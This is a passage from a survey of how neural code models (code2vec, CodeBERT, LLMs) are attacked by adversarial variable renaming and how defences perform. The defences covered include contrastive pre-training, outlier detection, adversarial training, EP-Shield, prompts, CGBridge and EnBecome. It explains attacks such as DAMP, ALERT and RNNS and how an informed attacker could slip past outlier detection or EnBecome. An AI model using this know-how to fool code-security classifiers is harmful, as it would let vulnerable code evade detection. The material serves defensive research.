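Pre-training doesn't require labels, so it can use far more code. In *DOBF*, Roziere, Lachaux and colleagues (2021) replaced the names of classes, functions and variables with symbols such as `VAR_3`, and trained a transformer to predict a list of the original names.

DOBF hides every occurrence of a name, so the model has to infer what the variable is for. This is harder than the usual task of predicting randomly hidden tokens, because many of those are brackets or keywords, and a hidden variable name often appears again a line later, where the model can copy it. In one example, the model predicts the name `queue` for a list when the program removes items with `.pop(0)`, which takes the oldest item, and `stack` when it uses `.pop()`, which takes the newest.

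With all the names hidden, the best version of DOBF recovered 49.7% of them exactly. Roziere and colleagues then trained their models on other tasks, where DOBF scored higher than a model of the same design that had been pretrained only to fill in randomly hidden tokens. Its mean reciprocal rank for code search (on a scale from 0 to 1) was 0.383, compared with 0.308, and its F1 score for clone detection was 95.87, compared with 91.89. CodeBERT was still slightly better at clone detection, at 96.50. These tests used code with its original names, so they show that recovering names is useful training, but not that it makes a model robust to renaming.

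*ObscuraCoder* (2025) applied a related idea to models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, using about 55 million pairs of original and obfuscated programs in seven languages. The models did better on tests of understanding code and writing code that uses libraries than models trained with ordinary pre-training or with DOBF's method.

### Learning to match renamed programs

Jain and colleagues used altered programs differently in ContraCode, their pre-training method. It makes two versions of a JavaScript function by renaming variables, removing unused code and applying other changes. The model has to pick out the matching version from more than 100,000 versions of other functions. Its loss is

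−log [ exp(q · k⁺/t) / ( exp(q · k⁺/t) + Σ exp(q · k⁻/t) ) ]

where q is the vector of one version, k⁺ is the vector of its match, each k⁻ is the vector of an unrelated function, and t is a constant that controls how sharply the loss distinguishes between them.

The two factorial methods have a similarity of 0.644. If there is one unrelated method, with a similarity of 0.6, and t is 0.1, the fraction is 61% and the loss is 0.50. If training raises the similarity of the factorial methods to 0.9, the fraction rises to 95% and the loss falls to 0.05. The unrelated functions are essential because without them the model could reach a perfect score by giving every program the same vector.

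Jain and colleagues tested the embeddings on pairs of programs that solved either the same problem or different ones. In the harder tests, an attacker made 4 or 16 altered versions of one program in each pair and used the most harmful one. The table shows AUC as a percentage, where random guessing gives 50. RoBERTa here is a model trained to fill in hidden tokens.

| Pre-training | Original code | Worst of 4 versions | Worst of 16 versions |
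|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 74.04 | 25.83 | 4.51 |
| ContraCode | 75.73 | 64.97 | 58.32 |
| Both | 79.39 | 37.81 | 10.09 |

ContraCode was far more robust than training a model to fill in hidden tokens, and it did slightly better on original code. Combining the two methods gave the best result on original code but lost most of ContraCode's robustness. Filling in hidden tokens may bring back a reliance on surface details, which would explain both effects.

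Renaming improved accuracy less than the changes that simplify or compress code. In a test of predicting variable types, leaving renaming out of the pre-training lowered accuracy from 52.65% to 51.94%, while leaving out those changes lowered it to 50.69%.

### A recent test on four encoders

In *Invariant Pretraining for Robust Code Representations*, He, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave four existing models further pre-training on altered Java and Python programs. Their method, InvPT, trains a model both to match altered versions of a program and to fill in hidden tokens. One of its six kinds of change gives all variables random names. The other five rewrite the code, for example by turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop or reversing an `if` condition.

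InvPT also fixes a flaw in the matching loss. If a training batch contains several altered versions of the same function, the ordinary loss treats some of them as unrelated and pushes their vectors apart. InvPT gives all versions of a function the same ID and counts them all as matches.

The table shows results on Java250, a collection of solutions to programming problems, before and after InvPT. Clone detection means finding other solutions to the same problem, and classification means identifying which problem a program solves. He and colleagues score clone detection with a measure of ranking quality and classification by accuracy. They made the altered test programs by applying all the changes together. ContraBERT_C and ContraBERT_G are versions of CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT already trained to match altered programs.

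| Model | Clone detection: original | Clone detection: altered | Classification: original | Classification: altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 77.28 → 82.44 | 51.16 → 59.27 | 97.80 → 98.16 | 65.81 → 70.10 |
| GraphCodeBERT | 82.15 → 84.41 | 53.52 → 62.30 | 97.97 → 98.08 | 67.51 → 71.30 |
| ContraBERT_C | 82.19 → 82.63 | 49.64 → 60.68 | 97.90 → 98.07 | 67.33 → 71.35 |
| ContraBERT_G | 83.47 → 84.53 | 53.79 → 62.24 | 98.15 → 98.21 | 68.57 → 71.48 |

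InvPT improved every score in the table without the loss on original code that Jain and colleagues saw with labelled data. It also helped on C++ programs, although its training included no altered C++ code. But over all four datasets, it typically recovered just 30% of the loss in clone detection and only 9% of the loss in classification. The test used the same six kinds of change as the training, so the method might do worse against other kinds, as the models in Risse and Böhme's tests did.

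The scores don't show how much of the lost accuracy came from renaming. In the CREAM tests, misleading names alone lowered CodeBERT's accuracy on a similar classification task by only about two points, so the other rewrites, or their combination with renaming, may account for much of the loss here. Random strings also tend to split into more tokens than ordinary names. Because the models read at most 400 tokens of each program, renaming may have cut off the end of some programs.

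He and colleagues credit the matching loss with most of the improvement, but their results don't clearly show this. Without that loss, CodeBERT was trained only to fill in hidden tokens in original and altered programs, which is close to plain augmentation. On the altered clone detection tests, this training gave slightly more than half of InvPT's average gain over the four datasets. It worked less well on original code, where it lowered the score on one C and C++ dataset from 85.47 to 83.87, while the full method raised it to 88.81. Each figure comes from a single training run, so differences of about a point could be due to chance.

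## Defences tested under attack

Training on renamed code prepares a model for one kind of renaming, chosen in advance. A defence also has to work when an attacker searches for the most harmful name. Yefet and colleagues ran DAMP against code2vec with six different defences:

- **Masking at test time** replaces every variable name with UNK before the trained network reads the method.
- **Training without names** applies the same masking during training as well.
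- **Outlier detection** masks only the variable name that fits the rest of the method worst.
- **Adversarial training** trains the network on ordinary methods and attacked versions of them together.
- **Adversarial fine-tuning** trains the network normally, then makes one pass over attacked versions only.
- **A smaller vocabulary** keeps only the most common names and turns the rest into UNK.

The table shows F1 without an attack and robustness to non-targeted attacks.

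| Defence | F1 without attack | Robustness to renaming | Robustness to insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 6.00% | 21.83% |
| Masking at test time | 79.98 | 100% | 100% |
| Training without names | 90.40 | 100% | 100% |
| Outlier detection | 97.92 | 74.35% | 96.73% |
| Adversarial training | 94.98 | 68.80% | 99.33% |
| Adversarial fine-tuning | 85.12 | 13.59% | 31.07% |
| Vocabulary of 100,000 | 98.99 | 2.61% | 19.64% |
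| Vocabulary of 50,000 | 98.00 | 3.18% | 20.01% |
| Vocabulary of 10,000 | 92.66 | 6.56% | 31.13% |

Masking makes renaming attacks impossible because every name becomes identical in the network's input. It lowers F1 by 20 points if the network was trained with names, but by only about 10 if it was trained without them. An attacker can still change a method's structure. For example, adding an unused variable adds leaf pairs to the input, even if the variable is called UNK.

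The smaller vocabularies hardly helped, and the two larger ones left code2vec slightly more vulnerable than before. Adversarial fine-tuning also did badly, which surprised Yefet and colleagues. It trains on much the same examples as adversarial training but leaves out the ordinary methods.

### How outlier detection chooses a name

Outlier detection assumes that an attacker's name will have little to do with the other words in the method. For each variable z, it computes

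d(z) = ‖ (1/|S|) · Σ vec(v) − vec(z) ‖

where S is the set of identifiers and literal values in the method, and the sum runs over all of them except z. This is roughly the distance between z's vector and the average of the others. If the largest distance in the method is above a threshold, the defence replaces that variable's name with UNK. Otherwise, it leaves the method alone.

Suppose a method has five symbols with two-dimensional vectors, and the vectors of the four besides `array` add up to (4, 4). Dividing that sum by 5 gives (0.8, 0.8). If `array` has the vector (1.5, 0.5), its distance from that point is 0.76. If an attacker renames it to `ttypes`, with the vector (−1, 3), the distance rises to 2.84.

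Yefet and colleagues set the threshold at 2.7, so the defence would mask `ttypes` here. code2vec would lose the information in the name `array`, but the new name couldn't mislead it. A lower threshold stops more attacks but also masks more harmless names. They chose 2.7 because it gave about 75% robustness on their validation data and reduced F1 by about 2%.

Both defences made targeted attacks much less successful on average. When DAMP renamed a variable, its average success rate over the ten target labels fell from 39% to 10% with outlier detection and to 7% with adversarial training. But outlier detection hardly helped against the target `load`, where the success rate fell only from 44% to 40%, compared with 12% with adversarial training. Names that suggest `load` may be common enough to fit in with the rest of a method.

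The formula also masks at most one name per method. That is enough against DAMP, which changes only one name, but an attacker who renamed two variables could get at least one new name past the defence.

### What the comparison leaves out

The F1 scores, like the attack results, cover only methods that the original code2vec labelled correctly. They count a retrained network's new mistakes but leave out any methods it labels correctly that the original got wrong, so retraining appears to reduce accuracy more than it does. The bias may be small, since the network retrained with 100,000 names scored 98.99.

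The second, more serious limitation is that Yefet and colleagues assumed the attacker could see code2vec but not a defence placed in front of it. An attacker who knew about outlier detection could compute the same distances and consider only names below the threshold. The 74.35% therefore measures how well the defence works against an attacker who doesn't know it is there. Adversarial training changes the network itself, so DAMP could presumably use the retrained network's gradients. If so, the 68.80% for adversarial training comes from a harder test, and the table doesn't show that outlier detection is the better defence.

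### Training against the worst case

Adversarial training treats learning as a contest between the model and an attacker. Ramakrishnan and colleagues write it as

min_w E [ max_q L(w, q(x), y) ]

The attacker chooses the change q to program x that maximises the loss L. Training then finds the weights w that minimise the average of this worst-case loss over the training programs x and their labels y.

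Suppose that with one set of weights, a program has a loss of 0.1 under its original name and 3.0 under the worst new name. With a second set, the losses are 0.4 and 0.7. The first set is better under the ordinary training objective (0.1 against 0.4), while the second is better under the min-max objective (0.7 against 3.0). Yefet and colleagues add the ordinary loss to the loss under attack, and the second set is also better by that measure here (1.1 against 3.1). Their version made training about three times slower.

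Finding the true worst case for every program would take far too long, so Ramakrishnan and colleagues apply their eight kinds of change before training starts. During training, they only have to use the gradient to fill the holes these changes leave in the code, then keep whichever change gives the highest loss.

They compared this with ordinary training and two alternatives that need less computation. Augmentation adds a randomly altered copy of each program. Random-name training involves searching for the worst kind of change but filling its holes with random names. Each cell in the table gives F1 without an attack, then F1 when the attacker makes the most damaging single change.

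| Training | seq2seq, Java | seq2seq, Python | code2seq, Java | code2seq, Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 37.8 / 23.3 | 28.9 / 16.2 | 41.4 / 24.6 | 37.4 / 21.0 |
| Augmentation | 38.8 / 27.8 | 29.8 / 20.9 | 42.3 / 23.4 | 36.8 / 20.8 |
| Random names | 40.0 / 27.5 | 36.6 / 29.8 | 42.3 / 28.1 | 37.6 / 22.5 |
| Names from the gradient | 40.7 / 32.0 | 36.2 / 32.2 | 43.6 / 31.6 | 37.3 / 23.8 |

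Adversarial training with gradient names gave the best score under attack in every column. Across the study's four datasets, it raised that score by an average of about 14 points for seq2seq and 6 for code2seq. Ramakrishnan and colleagues suggest that code2seq gains less because one change to a program can alter many of its syntax-tree paths.

Adversarial training on single changes also helped against attacks that made several changes. On a second Java dataset, five changes lowered seq2seq's score from 32.3 to 9.8 with ordinary training, but only from 37.8 to 29.7 with adversarial training.

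Unlike code2vec, these models mostly did better on unaltered code after adversarial training. One likely reason is that Ramakrishnan and colleagues used only 150,000 training programs per dataset, so the altered versions served as useful extra data. code2vec, trained on millions of methods, had less to gain from extra data. The scores cover all eight kinds of change, so they don't measure how much protection the models gained against renaming alone.

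### Declining to answer and removing code

*Adversarial Robustness for Code* (Bielik and Vechev, 2020) combines adversarial training with abstention and pruning. Abstention lets the model avoid some mistakes by declining to make a prediction. Pruning removes parts of the syntax tree before the model reads it, so renaming a variable cannot affect the prediction if pruning has removed the part that contains it.

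Abstention reduces coverage, the share of programs a model classifies. If a model answers for 60 programs out of 100 and an attack fails on 57 of those, the model is 95% robust on the programs it answers for, but it gives no answer for the other 40.

Pruning takes more computation. According to Ramakrishnan and colleagues, it requires training several models and solving a computationally demanding optimisation problem to decide what to remove. They also point out that Bielik and Vechev trained against a weaker attacker, which used a greedy search with few candidates. They suggest that pruning could be added to their own method, but didn't try it.

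### Retraining against attacks that query the model

ALERT's developers also released versions of CodeBERT fine-tuned on adversarial examples. Zhang and colleagues attacked these models with RNNS and MHM. In clone detection, RNNS succeeded 13% of the time, compared with 47% against their own undefended CodeBERT. In authorship attribution, its success rate was 52%, compared with 73%.

In vulnerability detection, the defended model was easier to fool than the undefended one. RNNS succeeded 95% of the time against the defended model, compared with 69% against the undefended model, and MHM succeeded 92% of the time, compared with 51%. Zhang and colleagues don't discuss this result. The two models came from different teams, so the fine-tuning may not be the only cause, but it didn't protect the model from other attacks.

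Zhang and colleagues then retrained CodeBERT on examples from RNNS, using contrastive training, the approach behind ContraCode. The table shows accuracy and attack success rates before and after retraining.

| Task | Accuracy | RNNS | MHM | ALERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authorship attribution | 83% → 91% | 73% → 20% | 65% → 24% | 35% → 14% |
| Vulnerability detection | 64% → 65% | 69% → 40% | 51% → 24% | 52% → 25% |
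| Java250 (problem solved) | 97% → 98% | 75% → 20% | 74% → 7% | 51% → 43% |

Retraining helped against all three attacks and didn't lower accuracy. The large gain in authorship attribution accuracy is only a rough estimate because the test set is very small. On Java250, retraining nearly eliminated successful MHM attacks but hardly helped against ALERT.

### Restoring suspicious names

Mu and colleagues try to replace an attacker's name with a good one, rather than just remove it as masking does. They asked GPT-4 to rewrite about 50,000 adversarial examples with more natural names, and kept the roughly 46,000 rewrites that restored the classifier's correct answer. They then used half of these to train Qwen2.5-Coder, a 7-billion-parameter language model, to rename identifiers in the same way. They call the resulting system EP-Shield.

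In one example, a method combines four bytes into a floating-point number. An attack renames `float4` to `F256` and `d` to `j`, and the model then summarises the method as "Calculate the F256 value of two bits". EP-Shield renames the method to `calculateFloat` and expands `mant` to `mantissa`, after which the summary correctly mentions a float and four bytes.

The table shows how often each defence restored CodeBERT's correct answer, averaged over ALERT, BeamAttack, MHM and WIR-Random.

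| Task | Adversarial fine-tuning | GPT-4 | EP-Shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clone detection | 89% | 97% | 99% |
| Vulnerability detection | 92% | 98% | 96% |
| Code summarisation | 75% | 92% | 91% |

EP-Shield's advantage over fine-tuning varied widely. In clone detection with CodeGPT, EP-Shield restored 98% of the answers and fine-tuning only 21%. In vulnerability detection with PLBART, both restored about 87%.

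EP-Shield also worked against RNNS, an attack it hadn't seen in training, restoring 87% to 99.5% of the answers in vulnerability detection. In authorship attribution, a task it hadn't trained on either, it restored only 69% to 77%. Renaming variables to follow common conventions may remove some of the habits that identify a programmer, so this defence is poorly suited to the task.

Mu and colleagues obtained these percentages by using EP-Shield to repair examples that had already fooled an undefended classifier. They did not test against an attacker who could query the classifier and EP-Shield together and search for names that EP-Shield leaves alone or replaces badly, so the percentages don't measure robustness in the usual sense. The retraining tests with RNNS were harder because the attacks could search for new names against the retrained models.

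The paper also doesn't report how accurate the classifiers are on ordinary programs that EP-Shield has rewritten. EP-Shield would rewrite such programs fairly often, given its false alarms on unaltered code.

Running a large model in front of a small classifier is expensive too. ALERT can make more than 2,000 queries of about 300 tokens each to attack one program. Mu and colleagues estimate that screening all of these queries with GPT-4 would cost about $18 at the prices they paid, so they trained a smaller model.

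### Warning language models about names

A language model can follow instructions, so the simplest defence is to warn it. In *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) tried two kinds of prompt in their Face/Off tests. One included examples of renamed code with the correct answers. The other warned that names might have been changed and told the model to replace them with placeholders before answering.

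The prompts hardly affected scores on code with its original names, and they improved several scores on code with misleading names. However, no prompt raised scores on misleading names to the level of those on original names. For GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek-Coder-V2, scores on misleading names stayed below those on placeholders even with the best prompt. A model that fully followed the instruction to use placeholders should have done about as well as one given placeholders from the start. An ordinary renaming tool would replace the names more reliably than a prompt.

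Shen and colleagues also fine-tuned three smaller models to summarise code, training them on code with original names, placeholders, or an equal mixture of the two. The table shows how closely the models' summaries matched reference summaries.

| Model | Fine-tuned on | Test: original | Test: placeholders | Test: misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | Original names | 19.50 | 13.75 | 9.84 |
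| CodeBERT | Placeholders | 18.49 | 15.83 | 13.83 |
| CodeBERT | Mixture | 19.31 | 15.91 | 10.37 |
| CodeT5 | Original names | 22.64 | 16.75 | 11.69 |
| CodeT5 | Placeholders | 20.85 | 19.24 | 14.95 |
| CodeT5 | Mixture | 22.68 | 19.28 | 12.34 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | Original names | 22.22 | 13.63 | 12.31 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | Placeholders | 20.73 | 17.87 | 15.95 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | Mixture | 21.34 | 17.81 | 13.17 |

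Training on the mixture helped the models a lot with missing names but little with misleading ones. Using names still helped the models on half of the training examples, and no example had a misleading name. Fine-tuning on placeholders alone helped more with misleading names but lowered scores on original code by 1 to 2 points.

Training on placeholders would work better still if combined with masking. If a tool replaced all the names with placeholders before CodeT5 processed the code, the version trained on placeholders would score 19.24 whatever the original names were. Without the tool, that version scores 14.95 when the names are misleading. The drawback is that ordinary CodeT5 scores higher, at 22.64, on code with good names.

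### Giving a language model the program's structure

Another approach keeps the names but adds information that doesn't depend on them. *Bridging Code Graphs and Large Language Models for Better Code Understanding* (Chen, Chu and colleagues, 2025) describes CGBridge, a system that turns a program into a graph whose edges show its syntax, the order in which statements run, and how values pass between variables. A graph neural network encodes the graph, and a second network, the bridge, converts the result into 32 vectors, which the language model receives before the instruction and the code. The language model's weights never change, so only the added networks need training.

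Chen and colleagues tested summaries of Python functions before and after they replaced all function and variable names with random ones. A language model rated the summaries from 0 to 4. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that uses less compute because it trains a small number of added weights. The "graph as text" version lists the graph's nodes and edges in the prompt.

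| Version | Original names | Random names | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 2.78 | 2.71 | −2.5% |
| LoRA | 2.83 | 2.40 | −15.2% |
| Graph as text | 2.96 | 2.13 | −28.4% |
| CGBridge | 3.23 | 3.22 | −0.3% |

CGBridge produced the best summaries, and its performance barely dropped when the names changed. But the unmodified model's performance dropped only 2.5%, so CGBridge had little loss to prevent. The results show more clearly that fine-tuning with LoRA made the model rely much more on names.

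Chen and colleagues tested CGBridge with a fixed renaming and didn't try an attack. The graph's identifier nodes contain the text of the identifiers, and the language model still reads the renamed code, so an attacker could search for names that mislead the graph network, the language model or both. CGBridge adds little running time, raising the average per program from about 299 to 371 milliseconds.

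### Guarantees for a limited number of renamings

A defence that survives known attacks may still fail against a better one. Research on certified robustness aims to prove that no attack of a certain size can change a prediction. *Enhancing and Reporting Robustness Boundary of Neural Code Models* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2026) offers such a proof for renaming, along with a defence called EnBecome that needs no retraining.

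EnBecome makes 100 copies of a program. In each copy, it picks 90% of the identifiers at random and inserts, replaces or deletes characters in them, so `env` might become `enQv`. The classifier labels every copy, and EnBecome uses the most common label. A name chosen by an attacker often misleads the classifier only with its exact spelling, so most of the edited copies get the correct label again.

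The proof depends on how many of the attacker's names survive in a copy. Suppose a program has h identifiers, each copy leaves k of them untouched, and the attacker has renamed r. The probability that at least one of the attacker's names is among the untouched ones is

β = 1 − C(h−r, k) / C(h, k)

If all the other names were erased, the original and attacked programs would give identical copies whenever the untouched names included none of the attacker's. The attack could then change the vote only in a share β of the copies. Let p be the probability that a copy of the original program gets the correct label. The 100 votes provide a lower and an upper estimate of p, and the proof guarantees the label if

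p_low − β · p_high > 0.5

If a program has 10 identifiers and each copy leaves one of them untouched, β = r/10. If all 100 copies get the correct label, p_low is 0.93 and p_high is almost 1. With four renamed identifiers, the result is 0.53, so the label is safe. With five, it is 0.43, and the guarantee no longer holds. If only 80 copies get the correct label, the estimates are about 0.65 and 0.90, and the guarantee covers only one renamed identifier.

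For CodeBERT, Han and colleagues report that the guarantee covers an average of 1.63 of 6.55 identifiers in vulnerability detection and 2.39 of 8.20 in clone detection. Some programs have less protection than this, or none. Successful RNNS attacks by Zhang and colleagues renamed about 3.6 variables on average, more than the average guarantee covers in either task.

A more basic problem is that the proof assumes EnBecome erases the chosen names, when it only edits their characters. In one of the paper's examples, an attack renames `nbits` to `mp3`. Random edits might turn these into `nbQits` and `mQp3`, which are still different, so the copies of the two programs don't match as the proof requires. The proof also multiplies two probabilities as if they were independent, which they may not be. Using β alone in place of β · p_high would fix the second error, but because of the first, the reported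 guarantees don't hold for the method Han and colleagues tested. To fix this, they would need to replace the chosen names with a mask symbol and measure the results again.

EnBecome may still be a useful defence without the guarantee. In vulnerability detection, it lowered the average success rate of ALERT, MHM and a third attack, CODA, from 42% to 10%. Accuracy rose slightly, from 61.86% to 62.15%, although the abstract reports a drop. In clone detection, the success rate fell from 22% to 1% and accuracy did not change. Making 1,000 copies instead of 100 did not improve the results further.

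Other models remained more vulnerable. Even with the defence, ALERT succeeded 25% of the time against GraphCodeBERT and 30% against StarCoder, a larger language model for code. As with EP-Shield, the researchers appear to have tested the defence on adversarial examples made for the undefended models. An attacker who could query the defended model might find names that still mislead it after small changes in spelling.

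EnBecome's main drawback is that it runs the classifier 100 times for each program. It took 0.72 seconds per program in vulnerability detection and 1.54 seconds in clone detection, compared with 0.01 to 0.02 seconds for two defences that retrain the model. With a commercial model billed per query, EnBecome would multiply the bill by 100. However, preparing one of the retrained models took 39 hours.

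### What each defence gives up

| Defence | Main cost | Could the attacker respond to the defence? |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | All information in variable names | Makes no difference for renaming |
| Outlier detection | Some harmless names | No |
| Adversarial training | Longer training, sometimes accuracy | Yes |
| EP-Shield | A second, larger model and some false alarms | No |
| CGBridge | Extra networks to train | No attack tested |
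| EnBecome | 100 predictions per program | Apparently not |

Masking is the only defence here that no choice of variable name can defeat, but how much it lowers accuracy depends on the task. The loss is large when the answer is a name or a description, as in function naming and code summarisation. It is probably much smaller in tasks such as recognising algorithms, where code2vec's embeddings did at least as well after Compton and colleagues removed variable names from its training data. In vulnerability detection, EnBecome altered 90% of the identifiers in every copy without making CodeBERT less accurate, so names apparently contributed little to CodeBERT's correct answers.

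Adversarial training is the best-supported defence for tasks that need names, because researchers attacked the retrained models directly. DAMP still succeeded against the retrained code2vec in 31% of cases. The protection can also be much weaker against a different attack, as it was for CodeBERT on Java250.
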